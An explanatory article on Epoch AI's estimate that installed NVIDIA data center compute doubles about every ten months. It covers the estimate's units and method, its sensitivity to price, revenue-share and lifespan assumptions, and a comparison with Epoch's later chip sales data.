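# Epoch AI's estimate that installed NVIDIA AI compute doubles every ten months

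## What the estimate says and what it measures

The American company NVIDIA is the largest designer of chips for training and running AI models. In February 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of all NVIDIA data center chips then in operation and how fast that total had grown. Epoch found that it had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, doubling every ten months, to roughly 4e21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024. FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) per second, and 4e21 is a 4 followed by 21 zeros. About 4 million H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would supply as much. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals are 2.2x to 2.5x for the annual growth and 3.6e21 to 4.7e21 FLOP/s for the total.

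Epoch AI is an independent nonprofit, founded in 2021, that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centers. It announced the estimate on 13 February 2025 in a "data insight", its name for a short, self-contained analysis built around a chart. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sponsored the work. Epoch also published the quarterly figures, notes on method and a link to the code. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists the estimate among the ten most viewed pieces of the year. Epoch inferred the amount of installed compute from NVIDIA's reported revenue and a dataset of AI clusters, which are groups of chips that work as one computing system.

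### The units

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing many multiplications and additions at once. Training a model (adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve) is almost entirely this kind of arithmetic, and so is running the finished model for users. NVIDIA's AI chips are still called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they descend from graphics hardware. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the release price of an NVIDIA H100 as $34,000, and the largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

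A FLOP is one floating-point operation. FLOP measures an amount of work, as kilometres measure a distance, and FLOP/s measures a speed. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the capacity of a chip or a stock of chips in FLOP/s. Multiplying speed by time gives the amount of work. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 5e26 FLOP. The entire NVIDIA stock of late 2024, running at full speed, would do that much work in 125,000 seconds, or about 35 hours. No developer has the entire stock, so a real run uses a small fraction of it for much longer.

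A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic less precise but faster, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Modern chips also contain tensor cores, which are circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. According to Epoch AI's figures, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is on average about 11 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic without them, so a figure in FLOP/s means little without the number format. For the NVIDIA estimate, Epoch used the 16-bit tensor-core speed for every chip that has them. It used the "dense" figure, which excludes the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for calculations where the chip can skip zeros.

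These are peak speeds, the maximum that the manufacturer advertises, and real workloads fall short of them. *AI Accelerator Comparison Tables* (2024), a page on a personal website, reports that an H100 achieved at most 670 trillion operations a second on random 16-bit data in August 2023, about two thirds of its peak. This is one informal figure for one software library, and a full training run would be slower because chips also wait for data from each other. Epoch's total also counts idle chips the same as busy ones. If chips of every generation reach the same fraction of their peak, usable computing power also grows 2.3x a year, so the shortfall affects the growth rate only if that fraction changes.

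An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to the peak speed of one H100, about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 4e21 FLOP/s is about 4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents, but it compares chips by their 8-bit speeds, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of growth.

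### Stock, additions and the doubling time

What Epoch measured is an installed stock: the combined peak speed of all the chips in operation at a given date, minus those that have failed. If a stock grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it is g^t times as large. Setting g^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time, here in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

An annual growth factor of g = 2.3 gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 0.833, or 10.0 months. The ends of Epoch's interval, 2.2x and 2.5x, give 10.5 and 9.1 months.

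The table adds up the figures that Epoch AI published with its chart for each chip generation, meaning a family of NVIDIA designs. The first generation in the table is Volta, whose main chip was the V100, followed by Ampere (the A100) and Hopper (the H100 and H200). The totals and yearly growth factors are new calculations from Epoch's rounded numbers.

| Fourth quarter of | Stock (FLOP/s) | Growth over the year | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
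|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.6e19 | – | 92% | – | – |
| 2019 | 5.4e19 | 2.1x | 96% | – | – |
| 2020 | 1.4e20 | 2.5x | 74% | 24% | – |
| 2021 | 3.3e20 | 2.4x | 33% | 66% | – |
| 2022 | 8.5e20 | 2.6x | 12% | 87% | – |
| 2023 | 1.4e21 | 1.7x | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 2024 | 3.9e21 | 2.7x | 2% | 21% | 77% |

(Pascal, an older generation, makes up most of what is missing in the early rows.)

The installed stock grew about 149-fold in six years, which averages to 2.3-fold a year, or a doubling every ten months. Growth in single years differed considerably from that average, so using it to estimate growth in a particular year can give a badly wrong answer.

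Quarterly additions, the computing power of the chips sold in one quarter, can grow at a different rate from the installed stock. If a year's sales add 130 units to a stock of 100, the stock grows 2.3x. If the next year's sales are again 130, additions have not grown, but the stock still rises from 230 to 360, or almost 1.6x. The two growth rates match only when growth has been steady for years. Additions and the installed stock also differ in timing because, as Epoch AI notes of its sales data, delivered chips may take a while to come online.

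Epoch AI publishes growth rates for both the total stock of computing power and yearly additions to it. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard shows additions, for the chips of all the large makers together, growing 2.5x a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months. This rate is easily mistaken for a slight revision of the 2025 estimate. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the world's stock tripled, while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024.

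### Hopper's share and the four-year finding

Epoch also found that Hopper chips supplied 77% of installed NVIDIA AI compute at the end of 2024, although they had entered its series only in the first quarter of 2023. Older generations, it found, tend to drop below half of the total around four years after their introduction.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the second finding. If the stock grows by a factor g a year and every chip NVIDIA sells for s years belongs to one generation, that generation's share at the end of those years is 1 − 1/g^s. With g = 2.3 and s = 3, the share is 92%. Sales then switch to the next generation. The old chips stay in use, but the total stock keeps doubling every ten months, so their share halves every ten months. It falls from 92% to 50% in a little under nine months, reaching that level 3.7 years after the generation was introduced.

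Ampere followed this path closely. It first appears in Epoch's figures in the second quarter of 2020, peaks at 87% of the installed stock in late 2022 and is down to 47% in the first quarter of 2024, 3.75 years after it first appeared. Volta took somewhat longer, from early 2017 to the middle of 2021. Fast growth in the stock allows each generation to dominate it and then be displaced by the next. If the stock grew only 1.3x a year, a generation would make up at most 54% of it after three years of sales, and its share would then take 32 months to halve.

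The length of the sales period matters just as much. With s = 2, the crossing comes after 2.6 years. The four-year figure therefore depends on NVIDIA's release schedule as well as the growth rate, and a faster schedule would shorten it. The figure is based on the only two generations in the data that had completed the whole cycle.

Chips can stay in use after their generation's share of installed computing power falls below half. Ampere's share fell from 86% at the start of 2023 to 21% at the end of 2024 because the total grew, while Ampere's own computing power barely changed, from 8.4e20 to 8.2e20 FLOP/s. Older chips also stay useful for demanding work. For designs from the V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model (one of the largest of its time) that developers trained on it.

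*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the same succession of chip generations in a dataset of some 500 large AI systems. The V100 made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half by July 2024. Epoch took its generation shares from the same dataset, so the two were almost certain to agree, and the match adds little support.

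### What the figure leaves out

Epoch counted only the chips behind NVIDIA's data center revenue, which covers AI chips and networking equipment. The estimate excludes gaming cards, Google's TPUs (tensor processing units, which Google designs mainly for its own data centers), Amazon's Trainium chips, and all AMD and Huawei chips. It also excludes Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which had only begun to reach data centers in early 2025.

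The estimate of 4e21 FLOP/s covers only NVIDIA chips, not all of the world's AI computing power. Epoch warned at the time that it left out TPUs and other specialized chips, and that TPUs might provide as much computing power as NVIDIA's chips. According to Epoch's later sales data, NVIDIA accounted for over 66% of the combined capacity of the five largest chip designers by late 2025. The growth rate of 2.3x a year would apply to the world total only if computing power from other makers' chips grew at the same pace.

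The number of chips grew more slowly than total computing power, because each generation is faster than the last. The leading AI system of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 V100s. xAI's Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 Hopper chips. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit and, Pilz and colleagues estimate, over 50 times the performance.

The 2.3x annual growth comes from both more chips and better chips, and the split depends on which measure of chip speed is used. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 1.6x a year, which would leave about 1.4x a year for growth in the number of chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a slower general trend for AI chips of 1.38x a year, which would leave 1.7x. Both splits are rough because the speed trends describe new designs,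 while the installed stock always includes many older chips.

The installed stock is an even less direct measure of the computing power used in a training run. A run uses part of one developer's chips for a limited time, while the stock belongs to many owners who use it for many things. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 computing power for experiments, and less for final training runs and serving users. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown much faster than the stock, at about 5x a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI.

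Doubling the computing power also does not make a model twice as good. Epoch measures ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The best score rises by a number of points each year, while the chip stock grows by a multiple. According to Epoch, better training techniques and data also make a model of a given quality about three times cheaper to develop each year, even without new chips. When reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, arrived in September 2024, the index began to rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models not trained to do this.

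## How to build the estimate from revenue filings and cluster records

NVIDIA publishes its data center revenue every quarter, but not how many chips of each model it sold. For the quarter ending 26 January 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported data center revenue of $35.6 billion, 93% more than a year earlier. How much computing power customers got for that money depends on which chips they chose and what they paid for each.

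Public records such as company announcements and supercomputer rankings often give the model and number of a cluster's chips, but most clusters never appear in them. Epoch AI estimates that the clusters in its dataset account for only about 20% of what customers spent on NVIDIA's data center chips.

Epoch took the mix of chip models from the cluster records and the total spending from NVIDIA's accounts. To combine the two, it assumed that unrecorded clusters contain the same mix of chips as recorded ones. The calculation has seven steps.

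### Steps 1 and 2: count the chips and price them

Epoch began by counting how many chips of each model entered operation each month, using the dataset that Pilz and colleagues describe. To find clusters, they ran Google searches over consecutive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results, and checked the candidates by hand. For the NVIDIA estimate, Epoch dropped every record that lacked a starting date, a chip model or a chip count. It concentrated on clusters of at least 1,500 H100-equivalents. For the years before 2019, it looked only for the 20 largest clusters, to get a starting stock.

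When an owner replaces a cluster's chips, Epoch removes the old ones from the count. But closures are harder to track than openings, and old chips may be resold into another new cluster, so the records probably count some chips twice. Epoch estimates an upper limit on this error by assuming that a chip spends three years in its first data center. With the stock growing 2.3 times a year, it was 2.3^3, or about 12, times smaller three years earlier, so second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total. The effect on total computing power is probably smaller, because NVIDIA's revenue sets total spending in the estimate, and extra old chips in the records only shift the estimated mix toward older models.

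Epoch then multiplied each count by an estimated price, which was the chip's release price lowered by 30% for each year since release. An H100 that cost $34,000 when new would cost $23,800 after one year and $16,700 after two. Epoch chose 30% because A100s and H100s appeared to sell for about half their original price two years after release, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. When it tried price declines from 10% to 40% a year, estimated growth ranged from 2.3x to 2.4x a year and total compute from 3e21 to 5e21 FLOP/s. Lower prices give a higher total because the same revenue then pays for more chips.

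List prices are also an unreliable measure of what large customers pay. Pilz and colleagues note that most suppliers publish no wholesale prices, and cite analysts whose figures imply a 33% discount for Microsoft. They assumed an average discount of 15% for their cost estimates. Taking 15% off all of Epoch's prices would raise the estimated number of chips sold in every quarter by about 18%. It would not change the growth rate, because every year's figure would rise by the same proportion.

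### Steps 3 and 4: match the spending to NVIDIA's revenue

Chips go into use some time after NVIDIA sells them, so Epoch matched each quarter's new clusters with NVIDIA's revenue from three months earlier. Epoch acknowledges that this lag is a loose guess. The dates in the cluster records are also uncertain. Pilz and colleagues mostly had to use the date a cluster was first reported, and they expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. Epoch tested lags of one and six months and again got growth of 2.3x to 2.4x a year and totals of 3e21 to 5e21 FLOP/s.

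The next step scales the recorded chip counts up to NVIDIA's total sales. For chip model i in quarter t, n(i,t) is the number of chips in the records and p(i,t) is the price per chip. R(t−1) is NVIDIA's data center revenue one quarter earlier, and Σ means a sum over all chip models.

recorded spending(t) = Σ n(i,t) × p(i,t)

scaling factor k(t) = 0.8 × R(t−1) / recorded spending(t)

Epoch estimates sales of each model by multiplying every recorded chip count by k(t). If k is 5, the records cover a fifth of the spending, so Epoch counts each recorded chip five times.

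The 0.8 is the share of data center revenue that Epoch attributes to AI chips; the rest comes from networking equipment. This figure is unrelated to the roughly 80% of spending that is missing from the cluster records. Epoch kept the share constant, although it believes the true figure has moved between 70% and 90%. NVIDIA's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, probably lowered the share. Epoch reports no sensitivity test for this assumption, but the possible error can be calculated from the formula. A constant share of 70% or 90% would lower or raise the total by an eighth without changing the growth rate. If the share fell from 90% to 70% over six years, true growth would be about 2.2x a year instead of 2.3x.

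Epoch also repeated the analysis with yearly instead of quarterly totals, so that timing errors of a few months would matter less. The total stayed at 4e21 FLOP/s, but growth fell to 2.1x a year, a doubling every 11.2 months. This was the largest change in the growth rate across Epoch's tests.

Gaps in the quarterly data may be one reason for the difference. The estimated stock did not grow in the first quarter of 2019, presumably because the records contain no new NVIDIA cluster for those months. Scaling up zero recorded chips gives zero, whatever NVIDIA earned. Gaps like this make the early stock too small and later growth look too fast, but yearly totals fill them in.

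### Step 5: convert chips into computing power

Epoch multiplied the estimated sales of each model by that model's dense 16-bit speed, f(i). Adding up the models gives the quarterly additions:

additions(t) = k(t) × Σ n(i,t) × f(i)

Putting in the formula for k(t) gives

additions(t) = 0.8 × R(t−1) × [Σ n(i,t) × f(i)] / [Σ n(i,t) × p(i,t)]

Epoch calculates the estimate for each quarter by multiplying chip revenue by the average computing power per dollar across the recorded chips. Halving the number of recorded chips of every model would not change the result, so Epoch could work with a dataset that covers only a fifth of the spending.

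This example uses invented figures for one quarter. NVIDIA's data center revenue three months earlier was $4.375 billion, and 80% of that, or $3.5 billion, came from chips. Dividing the chip revenue by the quarter's recorded spending of $700 million gives a k of 5.

| Invented quarter | Older chip | Newer chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the records | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Price per chip | $10,000 | $30,000 | – |
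| Recorded spending | $100 million | $600 million | $700 million |
| Estimated sales (k = 5) | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 3e14 | 1e15 | – |
| Additions (FLOP/s) | 1.5e19 | 1.0e20 | 1.15e20 |

Now suppose that the records are twice as likely to include a newer chip as an older one. NVIDIA then actually sold equal numbers of both, and $3.5 billion pays for 87,500 of each. The additions come to 1.14e20 FLOP/s, only 1% less than before, but the newer chip's share of them drops from 87% to 77%. Uneven records distort each chip generation's share much more than the total, as long as the chips offer similar computing power per dollar.

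Coverage in the real records is about this uneven. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 20% to 37% of all H100s and H200s but only 8% to 16% of A100s. Coverage also varies by owner, from 43% of Meta's chips to none of Apple's. Because of this unevenness, they declined to analyse the shares of different chip types, and they warn that adding a single system can noticeably change the overall distribution. Epoch's finding that Hopper supplied 77% of the stock depends on chip-type shares.

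Still, a rough check against public production estimates gives no sign that the method overstated Hopper. Epoch's figures for late 2024 amount to about 3.0 million H100s and 2.6 million A100s, while the estimates that Pilz and colleagues collected are 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s and 1.5 to 3 million A100s. Epoch's Hopper figure is in the lower half of its range and its Ampere figure is in the upper half, the opposite of what a bias toward Hopper would produce, but the ranges are too wide to show whether the method is biased.

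Chips with unusually low computing power per dollar cause a larger error in the total. The H20, a Hopper chip that NVIDIA designed for sale in China, has about a seventh of the H100's computing power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that about 1 million were produced, none of which appear in the clusters they analysed. They cite a Financial Times report that NVIDIA was expected to earn $12 billion from AI chips in China that year. Epoch's method converts this revenue to computing power using the mix of chips in the recorded clusters, which by then was mostly H100s. At $23,800 each, $12 billion would buy about 500,000 H100s, but 1 million H20s have the computing power of only about 143,000 H100s. The difference is about 9% of the 4 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's total.

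To test how much the result depends on the records, Epoch removed the largest cluster in each quarter and ran the calculation again. The growth estimate rose to 2.4x a year, and the estimated total stayed at 4e21 FLOP/s. The result therefore doesn't depend on any single large cluster, but this test cannot detect a type of chip that is missing from the records.

### Step 6: remove the chips that have failed

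The stock at date T is the sum of all earlier additions, each reduced by the chips that have failed since:

stock(T) = Σ additions(t) × s(T−t)

The sum runs over all quarters up to T, and s(a) is the fraction of chips that still work at age a. Epoch assumed that chip lifespans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Under that assumption, about 2% of chips fail within two years, 9% within three and half within five.

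The 5-year figure is a compromise between two very different estimates. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed over 100,000 years of combined GPU operation on Titan, an Oak Ridge machine with 18,688 NVIDIA GPUs. Epoch takes a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU from their study. Titan may have been an unusually bad case, because its GPUs went through three rounds of rework and their reliability depended heavily on the details of the cooling.

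The longer estimate comes from Meta's training of its language model Llama 3.1 405B. Grattafiori and colleagues, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), list the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, and 268 of them were faults in the GPUs. The run used 16,384 H100s, so

16,384 × 54 / 268 ≈ 3,300 days

or about 9 years of operation per GPU failure. The geometric mean of 3 and 9 years is 5.2, which Epoch rounded to 5.

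Neither study measured how long a chip lasts before its owner has to throw it away. Many of these failures were temporary. Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, and automated systems handled the other failures. Epoch therefore treats both figures as lower bounds on a chip's lifespan.

Newer data from Meta also point to longer lifespans. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. About 37% of the interruptions fall into the same GPU categories that Epoch counted for Llama. With eight GPUs per server, this works out to one failure per GPU every 26 years. They also estimate a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which works out to one failure per GPU about every 9 years if the same 37% applies. Both figures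 leave out a group of connection faults, some of which also involved GPUs.

The assumed chip lifespan has little effect on the estimate. Epoch got a total of 3e21 FLOP/s with a mean lifespan of 3 years and 4e21 with 9 years, and growth was 2.3x a year in both cases. This is because computing power added in 2024 made up almost two thirds of the stock at the end of that year, and few chips fail in their first year under any of these assumptions.

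Epoch's published table shows little trace of the deduction for failed chips. Pascal chips stand at 2.2e18 FLOP/s in every quarter from the third quarter of 2018 to the end of 2024, although about 90% of them should have failed by then on Epoch's curve. The few declines in the table look more like the removal of replaced clusters than chip failures. If the deduction is missing, the error is small, because applying the 5-year curve to the yearly additions removes only 3% to 4% of the stock at the end of 2024.

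### Step 7: fit the trend and estimate the uncertainty

Finally, Epoch fitted an exponential curve to the quarterly figures for installed compute. The fit uses every quarter since 2019, so it depends less on the first and last values than a comparison of two dates would.

Epoch calculated its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which measures how much a result depends on which data the researchers happened to collect. The bootstrap draws clusters at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some clusters appear several times, and typically more than a third don't appear at all. Epoch rebuilt the whole series from resampled data 500 times. It published the middle 90% of the results as its intervals, 2.2x to 2.5x for annual growth and 3.6e21 to 4.7e21 FLOP/s for the total.

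The interval covers only the uncertainty about which clusters got into the records. All 500 runs used the same yearly price decline, 80% revenue share and lifespans. Resampling also cannot add chips that the records lack, such as the H20s. Epoch's price test alone gave totals from 3e21 to 5e21 FLOP/s, a wider range than the interval. The growth of 2.1x a year calculated from yearly totals also lies outside the interval for growth. A range of 2.1x to 2.5x a year, or roughly 9 to 11 months per doubling, would more fairly reflect Epoch's own tests.

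The growth rate is more reliable than the total because changing most of the assumptions raises or lowers every year's figure by a similar proportion. Only an error that changes over time can distort the growth rate. Epoch mostly tested different constant values, which partly explains why the results of those tests fell in a narrow range, from 2.3x to 2.4x a year.

### Growth from year to year

Subtracting the previous year's stock from each year-end stock in Epoch's figures gives the net addition, meaning new chips minus those that Epoch removed.

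| Year | Growth of the stock | Net addition (FLOP/s) | Net addition relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.1x | 2.8e19 | – |
| 2020 | 2.5x | 8.2e19 | 2.9x |
| 2021 | 2.4x | 2.0e20 | 2.4x |
| 2022 | 2.6x | 5.2e20 | 2.7x |
| 2023 | 1.7x | 5.7e20 | 1.1x |
| 2024 | 2.7x | 2.5e21 | 4.3x |

From 2019 to 2022 the stock grew fairly steadily. In 2023 it grew at a rate that would double it in 16 months, and in 2024 at a rate that would double it in about 8. Net additions were even more erratic, barely increasing in 2023 and then rising more than fourfold in 2024.

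NVIDIA's total revenue rose 114% in the fiscal year to January 2025, which accounts for a factor of about two in that jump. The other factor of two comes from an increase in the computing power that each dollar bought. Epoch did not observe this increase directly but inferred it from the mix of chips in the cluster records, where Hopper was replacing Ampere, and from the assumed fall in prices.

The slow growth estimated for 2023 is probably a timing error. The H100 boom began that year, and Epoch AI's later sales data, which also cover other makers' chips, show quarterly additions growing at roughly 6x a year in 2023. If H100 clusters entered the records several months late, the method would have attributed too much of NVIDIA's 2023 revenue to A100s and counted many of that year's H100s in 2024. Over 2023 and 2024 together, the stock grew 4.6-fold, or 2.1x a year, which is much closer to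 the long-run average than either year alone.

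## How to check the estimate against later sales data

In January 2026 Epoch AI released AI Chip Sales, a database that estimates how many AI chips of each model the large designers sold in each quarter. Its data start in early 2022 for NVIDIA, late 2022 for Google's TPUs and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch counted NVIDIA's chips without cluster records this time, so the new figures are a useful test of the 2025 estimate. The comparisons below use the release of 28 January 2026, which covers NVIDIA's sales up to late October 2025.

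### How the dataset counts NVIDIA's chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from "compute revenue", the part of data center revenue that NVIDIA reports separately from networking. Epoch splits each quarter's compute revenue among chip models, mostly using what NVIDIA's executives told investors, then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts. For example, NVIDIA reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January 2025. At $37,000 a chip, that is about 300,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so they add about 750,000 H100-equivalents.

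Readers can check the estimate against shipment figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In late 2025 he said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Rounding cannot explain the Blackwell gap, because Huang counted 6 million dies (pieces of silicon), two to a chip, and Epoch's figure is equivalent to only about 5 million. Epoch suggests that it may have assumed too high a price or credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Using Huang's two numbers instead of Epoch's would raise the estimate of NVIDIA's total computing power by about 8%.

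The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch partly fitted its Hopper prices to Huang's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a bug had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than Epoch intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been.

Both of Epoch's estimates also begin with NVIDIA's reported revenue. Comparing them can reveal errors in prices or in the mix of chips, but it is unlikely to reveal errors in the revenue itself.

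### Lining up the two series

In the new dataset, Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, even if they are not yet running, and does not subtract retired chips. The 2025 estimate assumed that chips enter service three months after they are sold, so the stock at the end of a year should be compared with all sales up to the end of that September. The new dataset leaves out chips that NVIDIA sold before 2022, so the table below adds the 2025 series' figure for them, about 0.42 million H100-equivalents, to the sales.

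The new dataset compares chips by their 8-bit speeds, while the 2025 series uses their 16-bit speeds. This difference has little effect on the check, because an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 in either format.

| End of | 2025 series (million H100-equivalents) | Growth over the year | Rebuilt from sales | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.85 | 2.6x | 0.61 | 1.8x |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 1.7x | 1.3 | 2.2x |
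| 2024 | 3.9 | 2.7x | 3.9 | 2.9x |
| 2025 | – | – | 11.1 | 2.9x |

(The rebuilt figures are new calculations from Epoch's quarterly numbers. They ignore chip failures.)

The two methods' totals for the end of 2024 agree to within about 1%. Neither method is accurate enough to expect agreement that close, and the breakdown by generation shows that some errors cancel in the totals.

### Hopper matches and Ampere does not

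According to Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA had sold about 3.03 million H100s, H200s and H800s (the China version of the H100) by the end of September 2024. The 2025 series has 3.0e21 FLOP/s of Hopper chips at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 3.0 million H100s. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch's 90% interval for a single quarter's H100 and H200 sales typically extends 15% to 18% on either side. Even so, a large error in the Hopper count now looks unlikely.

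The Ampere count was much too high. In the series that Epoch AI published in 2025, Ampere grew from 3.1e20 FLOP/s in early 2022 to a peak of 8.9e20 in the second quarter of 2024. That increase equals almost 1.9 million A100s. According to the sales data, NVIDIA sold only 1.02 million A100s and A800s (the version for China) from 2022 on.

Nearly all of the surplus comes from chips sold in 2022, which the old method puts at 1.7 million and the new one at 0.73 million. The old method probably assumed too low a price. NVIDIA's data center revenue in the fiscal year to January 2023 was $15.0 billion, and the old method assigned 80% of that, or $12 billion, to chips. Subtracting $1 billion for the first H100s leaves about $6,500 for each of the 1.7 million A100s, whereas Epoch AI now puts the price at $10,000 to $15,000. The A100 had been on sale since June 2020, and the old method assumed that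 its price fell 30% a year, so the assumed price was already less than half the release price.

By the end of 2024 the surplus Ampere chips made up only about 5% of the total, because so much Hopper compute had been added. They distort the middle of the series much more. If the rebuilt figures replace Epoch's from the second quarter of 2022 onward, an exponential fit over 2019 to 2024 gives growth of a little over 2.2x a year instead of 2.3x.

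The correction also removes most of the odd dip in 2023. Growth that year becomes 2.2x rather than 1.7x, and the yearly rates now rise steadily. Part of the dip came from recording H100 clusters late, but more of it came from the extra A100s at the end of 2022.

### The assumptions about price and revenue share

The H100 held its price much better than Epoch had assumed. Epoch's current average prices, which combine the H100 with the better-equipped H200, are about $30,700 for 2023, $28,200 for 2024 and $25,600 for 2025, a fall of roughly 9% a year. If prices had fallen 30% a year, as Epoch assumed, a $34,000 H100 from late 2022 would have cost less than $20,000 by the middle of 2024, and the same revenue would have bought around 50% more chips.

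This makes the accurate Hopper count puzzling. NVIDIA earned about $80 billion in data center revenue from February to October 2024. Dividing 80% of that by the 2.1 million H100s that the 2025 series adds over the last three quarters of the year gives about $30,000 a chip, which is close to the true price and far above the price given by the 30% rule. Something else in the calculation must have offset the low price. One possible cause is that the records list an upgraded cluster as a new entry and remove the old one. Any chips carried over would count twice in the recorded spending but only once in the stock, which would make each chip look more expensive. Whatever the reason, the accurate Hopper total does not support the price rule.

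The share of data center revenue that comes from chips also moved, as the figures in Epoch AI's revenue table make clear:

| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 – January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% |
| February 2023 – January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| February 2024 – January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
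| February – October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

A constant 80% is a fair average for the chips' share of data center revenue, but it understates growth from 2022 to 2024 because the share rose over that period. Over the two years to January 2025, compute revenue grew 9.1-fold, while data center revenue grew only 7.7-fold.

### The forecast was too low

At 2.3x growth a year, the stock of four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 would have grown to 9.2 million by the end of 2025. The stock recalculated from later sales data was 11.1 million, about 20% more. If Huang's Blackwell count is right, the projection was too low by an even larger margin.

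The same projection gives about 17 million for September 2026. NVIDIA sold 2.4 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, and three more quarters at that level would have brought the stock to 18 million. If NVIDIA's quarterly sales instead grew 2.5x a year, the rate Epoch later found for all chipmakers combined, the stock would have reached 22 or 23 million. The old trend therefore underestimates the current stock under any plausible assumption about NVIDIA's recent sales.

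A forecaster who used 2.3x a year still got the right order of magnitude, with an error equal to a few months of growth. The forecaster mistakenly expected the six-year average to continue, when the stock had been growing faster since the H100 boom.

### Why Epoch's growth rates differ

Epoch AI has since published two other rates that look like replacements for the ten-month doubling. In January 2026 it reported that the computing capacity of all the large chip makers had been growing 3.3x a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every seven months. In October, Juniewicz and You (2026) reported growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

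Both rates describe quarterly additions. Epoch fitted the trend on the January page to the computing power sold in each quarter, although the page refers to "total available computing capacity", which sounds like a stock. The 2025 rate of 2.3x, by contrast, does describe a stock.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. In it, additions grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each year after that. The last two columns repeat the calculation with 5 units of older chips already in use at the start.

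| Year | Additions | Growth | Stock | Growth | Stock with 5 older units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 6 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6x | 7 | 7x | 12 | 2.0x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 22 | 3.1x | 27 | 2.3x |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 59.5 | 2.7x | 64.5 | 2.4x |

Without older chips, the stock keeps growing faster than additions for years after the surge. If many older chips are already running, the surge barely affects the stock's growth at first, and that growth then speeds up while additions slow down. NVIDIA's history resembles this second case. Its sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.8 times those of a year earlier, but the installed stock grew only 2.2x that year because so many A100s and V100s were already running.

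Epoch's quarterly figures for NVIDIA make it possible to change one thing at a time.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA stock (Epoch's 2025 estimate) | 2019–2024 | 2.3x |
| NVIDIA stock, rebuilt from sales | End of 2022 – end of 2025 | 2.6x |
| NVIDIA additions | April 2022 – September 2025 | 3.3x |
| All makers' additions (Epoch, January 2026) | 2022–2025 | 3.3x |
| NVIDIA additions | January 2024 – September 2025 | 2.7x |
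| All makers' additions (Epoch, October 2026) | Since 2024 | 2.5x |

(The three NVIDIA rates after the first row are new calculations. Those for additions are exponential fits to quarterly sales.)

Installed NVIDIA compute grew 2.3x per year in the original estimate and 2.6x per year over a later period. Newly added compute grew faster, at 3.3x per year over nearly the same years as the later period. Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the dataset only in 2024, which could have inflated the combined trend for all makers, but NVIDIA alone gives the same 3.3x.

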